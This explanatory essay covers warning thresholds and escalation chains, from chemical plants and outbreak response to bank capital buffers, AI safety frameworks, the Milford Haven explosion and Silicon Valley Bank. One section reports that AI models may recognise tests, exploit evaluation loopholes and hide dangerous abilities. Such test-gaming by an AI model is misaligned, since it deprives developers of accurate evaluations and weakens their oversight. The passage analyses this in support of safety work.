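# Early-warning triggers and escalation thresholds: when a logged warning leads to required action

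## The steps from a warning to an action

Organisations that manage serious risks often decide in advance how much danger they will accept before someone has to act. A bank supervisor sets a minimum amount of capital, a hospital sets a score at which a nurse must call a doctor, and a chemical plant operator sets a pressure at which the crew must close a valve. An indicator is a quantity that an organisation tracks because it tends to change before harm occurs. A threshold is the level at which something is supposed to happen. It becomes a trigger when it carries a stated consequence, such as a report, a restriction or a shutdown. A tripwire is a trigger whose consequence is itself costly, such as stopping work.

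AI developers have adopted the same approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to put stated safeguards in place if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with, for example, biological weapons.

A trigger can fail even when the warning was correct and logged. Getting from a gauge reading to a closed valve takes several steps, often done by different people, and the process can stop at any of them.

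### The chain and its arithmetic

Suppose a chemical plant has one pressurised tank that normally runs at 5 bar, and the directors have set a threshold of 8 bar. Seven things have to happen before a high reading makes anyone safer.

1. A gauge measures the pressure. It may be broken, or sit in the wrong part of the tank.
2. An operator or a computer compares the reading with the threshold. The operator may be busy elsewhere, or may have stopped believing an alarm that sounds too often.
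3. The operator records the crossing. If it stays in one person's head, the next shift starts with no warning at all.
4. The operator escalates, which means passing the warning to someone with more authority, usually by a set route and within a set time. The route may lead to a manager who is on leave.
5. The manager decides. Waiting for one more reading is always an option, and often an attractive one.
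6. The crew acts, provided that it has the people, the tools and a valve that still turns.
7. Someone checks that the pressure has fallen. Without this check a half-closed valve passes for a closed one.

All of this has to fit within the lead time, the interval between the warning and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. If the tank would burst two hours after passing 8 bar, and venting it takes twenty minutes, the lead time is an hour and forty minutes.

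Suppose that the control system measures, compares and records in a single operation, leaving five steps, and that each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With seven separate steps, the figure drops to 48%. Perfecting one of the five steps raises it only to 66%, so even with a perfect gauge, about a third of warnings would not lead to action. To reach 90% overall, each of the five steps would have to work about 98% of the time. UNISDR's *Basics of early warning*, from the United Nations office for disaster reduction, applies the same logic to warning systems for floods and famines, where failure in any one part can mean failure of the whole.

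This sum can be compared with real chains in public health. Under the "7-1-7" target, health services should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response actions within seven days of notification. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, timed 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, timed 1,435 events in Thailand, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers 134 in Liberia. The last column below shows the product of the three separate rates, which is the result expected if the steps were independent.

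| Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | All three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% | 19% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% | 52% |
| Liberia, 2024–25 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% | 41% |

In Thailand and Liberia, multiplying the rates for each step gives a result close to the actual total. Liberia's figures also show how one weak step limits the total. Notification was almost perfect, but improving the other steps could not have raised the total above 59%, the rate for the response step.

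The reasons for delay differed from step to step. The officials whom Bochner and colleagues brought together most often attributed slow detection to health workers not suspecting the disease, slow notification to failures to report, and slow responses to a lack of resources. Responders took a first action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but completed the full set of actions on time in only 49%. Funding rules can also delay action. Gatkuoth Kai of the African Union Commission observed, at a meeting reported in UNDRR's *Closing the early warnings gap*, that every African country has a national disaster fund, but governments can draw on it only after a disaster. Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Road to Acting Ahead*, find the same pattern over three decades of humanitarian warnings, and favour early actions that the parties have agreed and financed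 before the forecast arrives.

### Why failures come together

In the five-country study, 27% of events met all three targets, compared with the 19% expected if the steps were independent. Six of the eleven outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, a group that includes Lassa fever, met all three, while none of the ten outbreaks of measles, polio and yellow fever did. The officials chose the events to represent their countries' risks, so these are not national success rates, but the mechanism is general. Some feature of the case, here the kind of disease, makes every step easier or every step harder, so an average across all cases hides a group in which the chain almost never works.

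Shared causes do more damage where an organisation relies on a backup. Suppose the plant fits a second gauge, and each gauge misses 10% of dangerous readings. If the misses are independent, both gauges miss together 1% of the time. If half of each gauge's misses come from a shared power supply, both miss together slightly more than 5% of the time, so the second gauge cuts missed readings by about half instead of by 90%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concludes from the operating experience of commercial reactors that such failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable, because they can defeat the redundancy that designers built in.

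In an organisation, a single manager or budget may cause several steps to fail together. A plant manager who is behind on deliveries may postpone the gauge's maintenance, discourage bad news and hesitate to stop production, all in the month when the tank is most likely to run hot. A good record on small warnings in quiet periods is therefore weak evidence that the organisation will act on a large one.

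### Four strengths of consequence

Triggers differ in how much action they require. At the invented plant, the same reading of 8 bar could have any of four consequences. These differ most clearly in the default action, which is what happens if nobody decides before the deadline.

| Strength | What follows at 8 bar | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | The control system writes the time and pressure to a log | Production continues |
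| Review required | The shift supervisor must examine the tank within an hour and sign a note | Production continues, and the supervisor has broken a procedure |
| Action required unless someone overrides | The crew must shut the feed within ten minutes unless the plant manager signs a waiver | Production stops |
| Automatic action | A pressure switch shuts the feed | Production has already stopped |

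A required review and a required action have opposite defaults. If the supervisor is tired, absent or undecided, the plant keeps running under a review rule but stops under an action rule unless someone signs an override. Automatic action also removes two steps, because nobody has to escalate the warning or decide to act. Someone can still override it, but only by disconnecting the switch or raising its setting beforehand.

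Designers of automated equipment use a finer scale. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, reproduces a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the system offers no assistance, about midway it gives the user a limited time to veto an action before it acts, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the standard advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. A pressure switch suits the tank because pressure is easy to read and an unnecessary stop does limited harm, but few indicators of a bank's health are as easy to read.

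Thailand's figures give some indication of what mandated action can achieve. Thai law requires thirteen dangerous diseases, including plague and Ebola, to be reported within three hours and investigated within twelve. Watakulsin and colleagues found that notification was timely in 95% of events involving these diseases and response was timely in 99%, both well above the rates for all events. Detection was timely in 71%, compared with 85% for all events; a legal deadline cannot start until somebody has recognised the disease. The comparison at best suggests that the deadlines help, because officials would presumably act quickly on a case of Ebola without them.

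### Rules and discretion

Stronger consequences leave less to the judgement of the person responding to the warning. With discretion, that person takes whatever action looks best when the warning arrives, whereas a rule sets the action beforehand. Discretion is useful because the person on the spot may know something the rule-writer did not foresee, such as that the gauge is faulty or that the crew is already venting the tank.

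The older argument for fixed rules was that officials do less harm by following them when they do not know how large the effects of their actions will be or when those effects will appear. A second argument applies even to a competent, sincere and well-informed decision-maker, who may set a threshold today, fully intending to act on it, and then prefer not to act when it is reached. Economists call this time inconsistency.

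Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the first formal account of whether someone who chooses the best plan today will keep to it later, if they are free to reconsider and everything turns out as they expected. Generally they will not, because the weight they give to an event depends on how far off it is. The exception is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate, for whom the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957. Most people do not appear to discount in that way. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give an example. Asked in February, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, most are apt to put it off. Their model represents this tendency with one number, β, by which a person multiplies the value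 of everything that is not happening now.

### The same decision in January and in June

The tank example shows how this makes a threshold ineffective. In January, the directors consider what to do if the pressure passes 8 bar. Stopping production would cost £10 million. Continuing would carry a 20% chance of a burst costing £75 million, an expected loss of £15 million. They decide to stop production if the pressure passes that level.

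In June the pressure passes 8 bar, and the costs and odds are exactly as the directors foresaw. But the £10 million cost of stopping is now due this week, while the burst, if it comes, is still some way off. Let β be one half, so that the directors give later losses half the weight of present ones. In January both losses lay in the future, so the directors halved both, to £5 million for stopping and £7.5 million for running on, and stopping was the better choice. In June they count the cost of stopping in full, at £10 million, but still count the loss from running on as £7.5 million, so they run on.

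The directors changed their minds because the burden of stopping had become immediate, not because of uncertainty alone, since the burst was just as uncertain in January. Uncertainty does make the decision not to stop easier to live with, because four times out of five nothing bursts and the directors look prudent. They may also believe that they will certainly stop next week. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such people naive, and show that when the burden of acting is immediate, even a slight bias towards the present can do them severe harm because they keep putting the task off.

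Strotz's remedy was precommitment, which includes "contriving a penalty for his future self". Suppose an inspectorate fines the plant for every override, payable at once. Running on in June then weighs £7.5 million plus the fine, so any fine above £2.5 million makes the directors stop, and the plant never has to pay it. If the fine is due a year later, they halve it too, so it has to exceed £5 million. If they also think there is an even chance that the inspectorate will let them off, it has to exceed £10 million.

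A fine can be too large. Suppose that in June an engineer discovers that the gauge reads high and that the true chance of a burst is 2%. The expected loss from running on is then £1.5 million, and stopping would waste money. Facing an immediate fine of £5 million, the directors would run on and pay it, since 5 plus 0.75 is less than 10. Facing a fine of £20 million, they would stop unnecessarily. Judged from January, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a burst exceeds about 13%. Without a fine, the directors in June would stop only above about 27%, but in this example an immediate fine of £5 million brings their threshold down to the January level.

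Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty explained why people do not bind themselves more often, because they will give something up to keep their options open. Governments hesitate for a similar reason. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) points out that policymakers hold back from strong commitments because these carry a larger penalty for deviating. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) treats this as a design problem, in which a good rule balances the value of the central bank's private information against the temptation the bank will face.

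### When waiving the rule really is best

Short-sightedness does not explain all of this. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the paper that made time inconsistency central to economic policy, reach the same result with a planner who gives the future its full weight. In their example, the government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, and says that it will not pay for levees. People expect it to protect the plain once enough houses stand there, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. Once the houses exist, the levees are the right choice. The loss came from what everyone expected beforehand, and only a law against building would have prevented it.

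In a general two-period model, people's decisions in the first period depend on the policy they expect in the second. A planner who waits until the second period to choose a policy treats those decisions as settled, and so ignores how expectations of that policy affected them. Choosing afresh each period is therefore optimal only if later policy has no influence on earlier behaviour, or if that influence does not affect the outcome.

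The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If the crew and the sales staff expect a waiver, they will run the tank nearer to 8 bar and promise customers the extra output. When the pressure then crosses the threshold, stopping costs far more than £10 million, and a waiver may be the sensible decision on the day. Similarly, a bank can take on more risk if it expects forbearance, which is a supervisor's choice not to take an action it could or should take. More patient directors or supervisors would not solve this problem, because impatience does not cause it.

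A penalty has to come from someone who will still want to impose it when it is due, and directors who fine themselves can waive the fine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem at AI companies, which may sincerely intend to put safety first but cannot credibly promise to maintain their standards without outside enforcement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that competitive pressure would undermine the companies' tripwires even if they were perfectly specified.

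## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

Whoever designs a trigger has to decide what to measure and where to set the threshold before anyone can enforce it. A penalty for ignoring a pressure reading of 8 bar does little good if pressure is the wrong thing to measure or 8 bar is the wrong threshold.

### Early signs and certain signs

Leading indicators change well before the harm, while lagging indicators change only as it arrives. At the hypothetical chemical plant, the temperature of the feed is a leading indicator because it might rise half a day before the pressure in the tank does. That gives the crew plenty of time to act, but on most warm days no harm follows. A bulge in the tank's wall is a lagging indicator. It is almost never a false alarm, but it would appear only minutes before the tank burst, too late to be of much use. A bank's capital ratio also lags, because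 losses reduce it only once the bank has recognised them.

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, had to choose between early and certain signs. It wanted an indicator that would prompt supervisors to make banks build up capital during a credit boom. Its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) describes how the candidates had behaved before earlier crises. Banks' losses were not useful because they are low in any boom, mild or reckless. Property and share prices rose above trend during the build-up but fell back long before the banks were in trouble, so a supervisor who followed them would have released the capital too soon. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, worked well before 2007 but less well over earlier US cycles. Private debt relative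 to the size of the economy performed best, as it tended to rise smoothly and far above its trend before the most serious crises.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Once there is an indicator, the cost-loss rule gives a way to set the threshold. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the harm occurs, p the probability of the harm, and e the share of the loss that action would prevent. An organisation that does nothing expects to lose pL. One that acts pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is the cheaper course when

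C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

Suppose acting costs 1 and the harm would cost 20. If action prevents all the loss, the organisation should act whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5%. If action prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 10%. The plant directors' January threshold of about 13% came from the same rule (10/75).

Lead time affects the threshold through e, the share of the loss that action would prevent. Suppose the probability of harm today is 8%, and acting today would prevent the whole loss. The threshold is 5%, and acting saves 0.6 on average (8% of 20, less the cost of 1). A week later the probability has risen to 12%, but acting would now prevent only 30% of the loss. The threshold is now about 17%, so acting would cost more than it saved on average. An organisation that waits for firmer evidence may therefore wait until acting is no longer worthwhile,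 even though harm has become more likely.

Applying the rule requires estimates of p and L, which are often the hardest part. The rule also treats a certain cost of 1 as equivalent to a 5% chance of losing 20. An organisation that could not survive the larger loss should act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of dangerous weeks and 5% of safe ones, at a plant where 1% of weeks are dangerous. Out of 10,000 weeks, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also sounds in 495 of the 9,900 safe weeks, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are genuine. The alarm is reasonably accurate, but safe weeks are so common that even a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than there are dangerous weeks.

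Under the cost-loss rule, if acting costs 1 and the loss is 20, a 15% chance that an alarm is true is enough for the crew to act on every alarm, even if action prevents only half the loss. But more than five in six of the resulting production stoppages will be unnecessary. Over two years in the job, a supervisor can expect about five false alarms and has roughly a 40% chance of never hearing a true one, so ignoring the alarm will look like good judgement.

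Short-sightedness makes this worse. Directors who give later losses half their proper weight, as the plant's directors did in June, double their threshold for acting. If action prevents half the loss, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. The probability of a loss after an alarm is only 15%, so they would ignore every alarm, including the genuine ones.

Reducing false alarms raises the alarm's credibility more than catching more dangers does. If the alarm sounded in 1% of safe weeks instead of 5%, 48% of alarms would be genuine. If it caught every dangerous week but still sounded in 5% of safe ones, only 17% would be. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, which gives up some real warnings or some lead time. If there is time, the plant can instead respond to the alarm with a less disruptive step, such as a second measurement, and stop production only if that confirms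 the danger. If the second measurement is as accurate as the alarm and fails for unrelated reasons, 77% of the weeks in which both indicate danger are dangerous, but both do so in only 81% of dangerous weeks.

Economists who study financial crises combine the two error rates in the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of safe periods with a false alarm divided by the share of dangerous periods with a true one. For the plant's alarm it is 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056, while an alarm that sounded at random would score 1. Dividing the odds of danger before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it, so here odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, again a probability of 15%. A low ratio is not enough to recommend an indicator, because the indicator may still miss most crises. One that caught a tenth of crises and sounded in 0.2% of safe periods would score 0.02, better than the plant's alarm.

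### A threshold for credit booms

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that national authorities can require banks to hold in a boom. They can lift the requirement in a slump so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The Basel Committee gave authorities a three-step formula as a starting point.

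1. Divide the total debt of households and non-financial firms, whoever lent it, by GDP.
2. Subtract the long-run trend of that ratio, calculated only from data available at the time. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points.
3. Convert the gap into a buffer. At a gap of 2 points or less the buffer is zero, and at 10 points or more it is 2.5%. In between it rises in a straight line, by about 0.31% for each point, so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%.

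Banks have up to a year to raise new capital, so the Committee wanted the gap to cross the lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis, but stay below it in normal times. It wanted the upper threshold to be low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. Thresholds of 2 and 10 gave a robust balance between missed crises and false alarms in the historical data.

The Committee dates the United Kingdom's crisis from the third quarter of 2007, and its figures show how tight the timing was. The last column gives the formula's result for each gap.

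| Quarter | Debt as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap passed 2 points three years before the crisis, as the Committee intended. It reached 10 points only one year before, so a full buffer announced then, with a year's notice, would have taken effect in the quarter when the crisis began. That timing assumes up-to-date figures, but Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, point out that credit and GDP data often arrive six to twelve months late. With a six-month delay, the authority would have been using the gap for early 2006, and the buffer in force when the crisis began would have been about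 1.3%.

The gap was also still rising in early 2009, partly because GDP was shrinking. Although it had risen ahead of the crisis, it was slow to fall once the crisis began, so an authority bound by the formula would have kept demanding the full buffer when banks most needed to use it. The Committee therefore leaves the release to judgement.

The gap gave no warning of some crises. In the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007, Germany's gap averaged about −11 points, and Switzerland's averaged about 1. The Committee attributes both crises to international exposures, which a measure of domestic debt can easily miss.

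### What supervisors did instead

The ECB (2019), the euro area's central bank, describes the system as "guided discretion", in which authorities consult the gap and then apply their own judgement. They must calculate and publish the gap and explain their decisions, but they have never had to follow it. In practice, crossing 2 points requires a review, but by default nothing changes.

Authorities have used that freedom. In *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, Herz and Keller (2023) found that buffer decisions tracked house prices and non-performing loans, and that the gap was not crucial. Döme and Sigmund studied the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023 and found that buffers depended on how a country funded its bank supervision and, above all, on whether it had chosen to keep a buffer in normal times. Neither the formula nor the additional indicators recommended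 by the EU's risk board explained the buffers.

In Döme and Sigmund's data, authorities were on average stricter than the formula, setting a buffer of 0.30% when it called for 0.16%. The median gap between credit and its trend was about −17 points, and the formula gave a buffer of zero in at least three-quarters of cases. A long boom pulls the trend upwards, so after a crash credit can stay far below it for years, and new risks can grow while the gap is still well below 2 points.

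The same study provides the best evidence for the formula. If European authorities had followed it before 2008, banks would have held nearly €290 billion of extra capital in 2006, more than the roughly €240 billion that EU governments later spent supporting financial institutions. This comparison makes the formula look better than it is, for two reasons. The Committee chose the levels of 2 and 10 using data that included this crisis. The total also reveals little about whether the capital would have been in the banks that needed it, and with a gap of −11 the formula would have required nothing for lending in Germany. Bank of England analysis reported in the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) suggests that UK banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting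 lending, which is above the formula's maximum of 2.5%.

Many authorities now require a buffer even when risks look ordinary, an approach known as the positive neutral rate. According to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), 17 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted it by 31 March 2026, and 25 had a positive buffer in force or announced. Target rates in the Basel Committee's survey run from 0.5% to 2%. Most authorities base them on stress tests, past losses and expert judgement. The Dutch central bank, for example, set its 2% rate in proportion to the €12 billion of losses that Dutch banks accumulated between 2007 and 2016. Only one authority derives its rate by mapping risk indicators to buffer levels.

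The pandemic showed why authorities wanted capital in place beforehand. Germany decided on a buffer of 0.25% in the second quarter of 2019 and released it in March 2020, before it had taken effect. No measure of credit could have predicted Covid-19, and an authority that waits for a credit signal and then gives a year's notice has no buffer to release when a shock has another cause. A standing buffer costs something every year, but it does not depend on predicting the crisis.

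*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics of the gap, argues that it has been a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability across many countries and crises. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) keeps the gap as the common reference point, while the ECB (2025) has suggested making it less prominent in European rules. Authorities continue to raise buffers in response to risk. The ECB's *Macroprudential measures* lists increases announced in July and September 2026, to 1.25% in Lithuania and 2.25% in Croatia.

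### Four kinds of threshold for AI

The Basel Committee could test its indicators against dozens of past banking crises. AI developers are trying to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, so they cannot check which measurements would have predicted them. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes four kinds of threshold.

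| Threshold | Indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used to train the model | Better algorithms can make a smaller model dangerous, and many large models are harmless |
| Capability | What the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen | Leaves out who will use the model and how |
| Risk | Estimated probability and scale of harm | Developers have little data from which to estimate either |
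| Outcome | Whether the model could uniquely enable a specified catastrophe | Developers have to think of the scenario beforehand |

Compute is the easiest thing to measure, and a developer knows it before training starts. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Forum regards compute as at best a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

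A risk threshold comes closest to the cost-loss rule because it directly sets how much expected harm is too much. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI. Developers have mostly settled on thresholds for capability, which is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

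A capability test covers only part of the path to harm. Someone also has to want to misuse the model, gain access to it, get past its safeguards and carry out the rest of the plan. Two models with identical scores can pose very different risks if one is available only to vetted laboratories and anyone can download the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers therefore use two thresholds in sequence. Crossing a capability threshold calls for closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The developer then estimates the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

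That estimate also depends on what the developer compares the model with. The developer can use a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools available in 2023, or count only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that of existing tools. A fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when its competitors are less strict. Marginal assessment allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If the limit is one unit of added risk, ten successive models that each add half a unit will all pass, even though together they add five units.

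### Why the threshold sits below the danger

A threshold has to be far enough from the danger point to allow for the time between readings, measurement error and the time the response takes. The tank bursts two hours after passing 8 bar. Suppose it bursts at 12 bar, so the pressure rises by 2 bar an hour. Suppose also that an operator reads the gauge once an hour, the gauge may read half a bar low, and venting takes twenty minutes. In the worst case, the pressure passes the threshold just after a reading, then rises by 2 bar before the next one and by another 0.7 during venting. With half a bar added for gauge error, the threshold has to be at least 3.2 bar below the bursting point, or no higher than 8.8 bar. The directors' threshold of 8 bar is therefore safe. If the operator read the gauge only every two hours, the limit would fall to 6.8 bar, and a threshold of 8 would be too high.

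AI developers also test at intervals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse, reports that as of 2025 OpenAI was to test at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase could, without testing again, train a model on almost four times the effective compute of the last one that passed. Its warning threshold therefore has to be well below the dangerous level of ability, with further room for the time it takes to build safeguards. For a US government project to build human-level AI, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a significant buffer between the abilities that staff must report and those that would halt development. Anthropic once had a fixed buffer in its policy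 but later removed it.

The plant's operators can convert an hour's delay into 2 bar of pressure, but no one can yet convert a fourfold increase in effective compute into a known gain in dangerous ability. Researchers do not understand the relationship well, and new abilities sometimes surprise developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) also notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power as it works out an answer. A model that passed its test in March could therefore cross the threshold by June without another large training run. Developers need a wider buffer when they know less about how fast ability is growing.

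### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a pressure gauge, may give different results when it is being observed. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real use, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A loophole can also raise a score if it lets the model pass without the ability the test is meant to measure.

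Concealment does the most damage to the value of a clean result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and its test detects the ability 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if half of all dangerous models recognise the test and hide the ability, the test detects only 45% of dangerous models, and the chance after a clean result is still 12%. If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the burden of the safeguards, and the safeguards work fully, the developer should use them whenever the chance is above 5%. A clean result would therefore justify releasing the model without safeguards in the first case but not in the second, even though the test scores are the same.

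Running more tests of the same kind may not help much, because a model that recognises one as a test is likely to recognise the next. This is a common-cause failure, like two gauges failing together because they share a power supply. The problem may be worst in the most dangerous models, if the general ability that makes them dangerous also makes them better at spotting tests.

One response is to add safeguards when a test is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some of those safeguards may be false alarms, aimed at an ability the model does not have. Under the cost-loss rule, they are still justified as long as the burden they impose is small compared with the harm they are meant to prevent.

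## How a recorded warning reaches someone with the power to act

At the chemical plant, the operator who sees the pressure pass 8 bar may not be allowed to stop production, so the warning has to reach someone who is. Whether it arrives in time depends on who receives it, in what form, how long they have to answer, and what happens if they don't.

The plant's lead time is an hour and forty minutes. Suppose the operator must call the shift supervisor, the plant manager and then two directors in turn, giving each half an hour to answer before trying the next. If nobody answers, the calls take two hours, and the tank bursts before they end. With twenty minutes each, the calls take eighty minutes, and the crew still has time to vent the tank. But when nobody answers, the shorter deadlines help only if the rules then allow the operator to order the venting.

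### How many alarms an operator can handle

The first way this process can fail is that the recipient gets too many warnings. Process plants have numerical limits on how many warnings a person should get. The main guidance documents are EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that needs no response should go in a log instead.

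According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, both documents set the most one operator can manage in the long run at an average of 12 new alarms an hour. The figure comes largely from the experience of the companies that helped write the guidance. In IChemE's example, an "alarm flood" begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical targets and the levels at which a plant should fix the alarm system itself.

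| Measure for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Alarms with low priority | About 80% | Under 50% |

The alarm rate matters because alarms queue when they arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. If each alarm takes two minutes, 12 an hour occupy the operator for 24 minutes, which leaves time to run the plant. At one a minute, the operator can deal with only half of them, and the backlog grows for as long as the flood lasts. If the operator takes them in order, an alarm that arrives two hours into the flood waits another two hours, and if it is the tank alarm, the tank bursts before the operator reaches it.

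Priorities help the operator respond to the most urgent alarms first, but only if few alarms are ranked high priority. At 12 alarms an hour, an operator gets 144 in a twelve-hour shift, and about seven of them are high priority if the share is 5%. Hills compared company alarm data with the standards in a thesis and found that engineers assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards advise. That would mean roughly 36 to 43 high-priority alarms on the same shift. Engineers have an incentive to rank alarms too high because they may be blamed for an accident if they rank one too low, while the operator has to deal with the consequences of ranking one too high.

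Plants can meet the limits, but many have not. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study by an industry consortium, covered 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third of the consoles had fewer than one alarm every ten minutes, the rate EEMUA recommends. About a quarter had one or two, and the remaining two in five or so had more than two, which is above the manageable level.

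### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and the neighbouring cracking plant. Operators shut most of the cracking plant's units but kept the main one running. About five hours later, that unit released some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which caught fire and exploded. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

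*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, traces the release to a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into a vessel with no outlet. When it was full, liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, whose pipework could not handle the liquid.

In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, or about 25 times the rate that counts as an alarm flood. Nobody can read messages that fast, let alone decide which ones matter. HSE found that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that their screens gave no overview of the process. An overview might have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, which no single alarm would have made obvious.

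Better alarms would not have removed every cause. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a modification the company made without assessing its possible consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The lead time was long, perhaps several hours, but by default the unit would keep running until someone understood the problem well enough to stop it. A rule to shut down if the operators could not account for the liquid within, say, half an hour would not have required them to find the right alarm among hundreds.

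### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also recorded the warnings and had months to consider them, but they had no deadline by which a recorded warning had to lead to stronger action.

The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and depositors began to withdraw their money. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

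The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at that point, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. A finding is a written notice of a weakness that the bank must correct. The milder kind is a "matter requiring attention" and the more serious kind is a "matter requiring immediate attention". The Federal Reserve also published the date of each finding.

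| Year issued | Findings still open in March 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | Oversight of technology |
| 2020 | 2 | Slow repair of security weaknesses |
| 2021 | 12 | Six on liquidity, all issued on 2 November |
| 2022 | 15 | The board, internal audit and risk management (31 May); interest-rate modelling (15 November) |
| 2023 | 1 | Risks from outside suppliers |

Twelve of the 31 warnings required "immediate" attention, including two of the six on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. Those two had been open for sixteen months when the bank ran out of cash.

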